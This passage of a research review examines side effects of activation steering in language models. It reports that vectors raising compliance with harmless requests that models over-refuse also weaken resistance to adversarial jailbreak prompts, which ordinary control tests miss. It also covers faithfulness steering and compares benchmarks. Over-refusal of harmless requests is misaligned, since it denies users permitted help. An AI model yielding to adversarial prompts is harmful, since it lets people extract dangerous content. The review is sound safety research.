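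For the methods with an adjustable strength, they picked the value that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. They scored safety with Llama Guard 2. The robust test paired each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 adversarial prompts, for 2,500 cases.

These are the results for difference of means. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts |
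|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose by 0.08 and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by 0.04, but safety under adversarial prompts fell by 0.28, which is 28 percentage points or 51% of the starting value. The paper's tables give absolute changes, while its text gives relative ones. The same losses in robustness on this model, which vary by method, therefore appear as 0.19 to 0.30 in the tables and as 35 to 55% in the text.

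Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 0.05 and 0.30, with an average of 0.16. Safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by an average of only 0.01, so a developer who tested only up to the control level would have approved most of these edits.

How much safety a model loses relative to the compliance it gains depends on how researchers measure compliance. For each point of compliance gained, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5 points of safety under adversarial prompts, while Llama 3.2 3B lost about 0.5. But the 8B model already answered 84% of the harmless requests, so it had little to gain. On a harder set, where it started at 43%, its compliance rose by 0.15 and it lost 1.9 points of safety per point gained.

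In Goyal and Daumé's results on Llama 3.1 8B, the methods that raised compliance most also tended to reduce robustness most. The methods may therefore differ more in how strongly they edited the model than in how selective they were. Separating these two explanations would require measuring compliance and robustness at several strengths for each method, but the paper reports only one setting per method.

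Their finding that general abilities survive is also less certain than it sounds. They treat the seven-point fall in MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B as statistically insignificant, but the measured loss exceeds even Raj's five-point limit. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed with difference of means. However, they edited only one token position, and Bhandari and Wade found that steering so few tokens can hide damage that appears when every token is steered.

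### Why the control test misses the damage

Goyal and Daumé plotted activations for different kinds of request in two dimensions. Harmful requests with adversarial text lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. A vector that pushes the model towards answering borderline harmless requests therefore also pushes it towards answering harmful requests with adversarial text.

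To see how this could produce their results, suppose a model refuses whenever its reading on a refusal direction is above zero, and steering subtracts 2 from every reading.

| Request | Reading before | Reading after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sounds harmful | 1 | −1 | Now answers |
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | Still refuses |
| Harmful, with adversarial text | 1 | −1 | Now answers |

Steering moves all three readings equally. The ordinary harmful request passes the control test only because it started far from the boundary. If this is what happens in real models, the control and robust tests detect the same shift at different distances from the boundary. Measuring the probability of a refusal, instead of counting refusals, might then reveal the shift without adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé leave the analysis of probabilities to future work.

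Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples did little to preserve safety under adversarial prompts. With difference of means on Llama 3.1 8B, safety fell by 0.28 with or without them. Developers could instead tune the vector or its strength on adversarial prompts, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect a model against new adversarial prompts.

Other 2026 studies find that steering for harmless purposes can make models less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness, reasoning or formatting weakened models' resistance to attack. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that CAA vectors could weaken or strengthen this resistance, depending on the behaviour they targeted.

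### More faithful reading of supplied text

In the second use, Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship. The model had learned that Arkansas won, but the faithful answer is Duke, because that is the answer in the text.

At the control level, the model receives no text and should still answer Arkansas. At the robust level, it receives an irrelevant text saying that Kentucky won in 1996, and should again answer Arkansas. The table shows the share of correct answers with difference of means.

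| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Steering made the models more faithful and barely affected answers from memory, but accuracy fell sharply when the text was irrelevant. The models rank differently by absolute and relative loss. Gemma had the smallest absolute loss, 0.13, but the largest relative loss, 93%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.21, or 46% of its starting accuracy.

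All five methods lowered accuracy on all four models, by 0.10 to 0.25, when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Whether this is a side effect is debatable, because in every training example that included a text, the right answer was to believe it. The examples didn't distinguish "use the text" from "use the text if it answers the question", so the vectors may have produced exactly the behaviour the examples defined. If so, adding examples with irrelevant text to the training set might fix this. The loss of accuracy matters to users either way, because their search tools often return irrelevant pages.

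### Competing claims to be systematic

Several research groups have described their own work on side effects as systematic, or said that no systematic work existed. At a 2025 ICML workshop, Raedler and colleagues presented a "systematic comparison" of steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models, which covered only social bias. Siu and colleagues first released their benchmark in September 2025. They renamed a later version *SteeringSafety* and described it in the subtitle as a systematic safety evaluation framework.

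In March 2026, Goyal and Daumé claimed "the first systematic evaluation of specificity in model steering" without citing either study. In August, Ong and colleagues wrote that there was no systematic account of how steering one behaviour affects others, although they cited *SteeringSafety* as evidence of side effects. In October, Yang and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically characterised the trade-off between intended effects and side effects. They discussed *SteeringSafety* but did not cite the other three papers.

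Each claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. Goyal and Daumé's claim is best limited to testing all three levels together, because Siu and colleagues had already measured effects on neighbouring behaviours. Ong and colleagues covered far more behaviours than anyone before them, but *SteeringSafety* had already measured effects between behaviours. Yang and colleagues have a good claim to the first broad comparison of whole curves across many methods.

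*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a steering method is reliable enough to deploy. It fixes one steering strength for each method and model, then applies three pass-or-fail checks: the vector must produce the target behaviour, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks must not fall by more than two points, and the target effect must last when the wording or format of the input changes.

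The next table compares the five larger studies. Its last column shows which studies tested ITI, activation addition or CAA in roughly the method's original form.

| Study | What they steered | Off-target measures | Strengths | Models | Original methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 5 safety behaviours | The rest of 18 datasets | One setting, chosen from −3 to 3 | 5 (1.5 to 8B) | CAA, with rescaled vectors |
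| Goyal and Daumé | 2 behaviours | 5 for each target | One setting, chosen from a short list | 4 (2 to 8B) | None |
| Ding and colleagues | 8 behaviours | 4 benchmarks | One setting, chosen from 9 or 14 | 6 (2 to 13B) | CAA |
| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 behaviours | 66 other behaviours | 5, summarised as a slope | 3 (4 to 12B) | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 500 concepts | 11 measures | Up to 14, shown as curves | 2 (2B and 9B) | None |

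No study is strong on every criterion. Ong and colleagues covered by far the widest range of behaviours, but they used only one kind of vector and ran no capability benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested the most methods and steering strengths, but their concepts are mostly topics for the model to mention. They also didn't measure how steering towards one concept changes the expression of the others.

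Yang and colleagues published a matrix showing which kinds of side effect each earlier benchmark covers. Their main criticisms are correct. AxBench measures only relevance and fluency, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* tests only one steering strength and has no off-target measure of safety or writing quality. They reasonably describe *SteeringSafety* as a study of safety, though it also covers scientific reasoning and questions on long documents.

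A matrix that included Goyal and Daumé would have shown a gap in SteerScope, which counts unsafe answers to harmful requests (a control test) but does not repeat the count with adversarial text. SteerScope does test one kind of changed input, requests in other languages, but this measures the robustness of general abilities, not of the neighbouring behaviour that Goyal and Daumé test.

Measuring many side effects matters because one is a poor guide to another. Yang and colleagues ranked their methods separately on each measure, and the rankings often differed, especially on the smaller model.

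### "ITI" and "robustness" in FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH* tests a method labelled ITI on eight behaviours, but this method differs from the original ITI, so a gap in the testing seems to remain. Ding and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream and added its direction at one layer. The original method edits attention heads and uses a difference of means, which Li and colleagues had found more effective than probe directions.

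The results are still useful for comparing probe directions with CAA. On Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over the eight targets, the probe vector lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on RACE, a reading test, and by 5.3 points on MMLU. CAA changed both by less than half a point. The two methods differed much less in on-target effect. In the hallucination test, CAA raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78, and the probe vector raised it to 0.83.

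That comparison favours CAA, but it uses one strength for each method. Ding and colleagues' formal rule picks the strength with the largest on-target effect and ignores capability. The published figures can't show whether a slightly weaker probe vector would have matched CAA's effect with less damage.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* also uses "robustness" for a different property, whether steering keeps working when the inputs change. Ding and colleagues divide the target score under changed inputs by the ordinary target score, and a method passes if its worst ratio is at least 0.8. This test doesn't measure whether steering changes neighbouring behaviour.

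The ratio is also flawed because guessing between two possible answers scores about 0.5. A weak vector with an ordinary score of 0.6 would keep 83% of that score even if steering stopped working completely. Ding and colleagues published full verdicts on refusal for eight combinations of model and method. Only CAA on Gemma 7B, with an ordinary score of 0.58, passed this check. All eight failed the check on producing the target behaviour.

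### What no study covers

None of these studies tests ITI at the attention heads across many behaviours while also measuring side effects. Cai and colleagues came closest. They applied ITI to five kinds of task, but mainly measured whether it achieved its aim. The trials of gated steering measured ITI's side effects over a range of strengths, but only for toxicity. Activation addition in its original form, which uses one pair of prompts and edits activations at the start of the text, has been studied even less. Wang and colleagues tested it on three changes of verb form.

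CAA has been tested more thoroughly. Raj's tests cover seven behaviours over a range of strengths and measure how each behaviour's vector affects the others. They don't include adversarial inputs, and they measure the effects on other behaviours at only one vector length.

There is also little evidence on large models. The largest model in the table is Llama 2 13B, from 2023. Da Silva and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they used other kinds of steering and measured whether it worked, not its side effects. Two studies described earlier did measure side effects on Llama 3.3 70B, but Sprejer and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features and measured only coherence and MMLU, and the study of longer conversations steered for only two traits. Anthropic's study of social bias used a large commercial model that is now outdated. Outside researchers rarely have the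 access needed to steer today's leading commercial models.

Nobody has plotted robust selectivity against steering strength either. Goyal and Daumé measured it at one setting per method, so it is unclear whether resistance to adversarial prompts declines steadily as steering gets stronger or drops suddenly. A developer would need to know this to choose a safe strength.

Choosing which neighbouring behaviours to test is a harder problem. Goyal and Daumé picked them by hand, which is easy for refusal but harder for a trait such as initiative, and they call for benchmarks that list related behaviours for each target. Similarity of meaning may be a poor guide, because the largest side effect Ong and colleagues found on Gemma 3 4B was between initiative and clearly explaining policies, which few people would have listed as neighbours. Researchers could instead use the measurements in Ong and colleagues'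 matrix to make the list, then retest the most affected behaviours with adversarial or misleading inputs.

The tests also use short exchanges. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommended evaluating steering in multi-turn conversations and in tasks where a model acts as an agent, but none of the five studies in the table centres on either. Tests of single answers can't show whether small changes in each answer build up over a long task or the model corrects them.

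The amount of generation and scoring required explains part of the gap. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model to test 67 vectors at five strengths. Extending this to 14 strengths, three methods (ITI, activation addition and CAA) and four models would take about 4.3 million answers. Scoring each answer on 67 behaviours would then take nearly 290 million judgments, not counting any capability benchmarks or adversarial tests.
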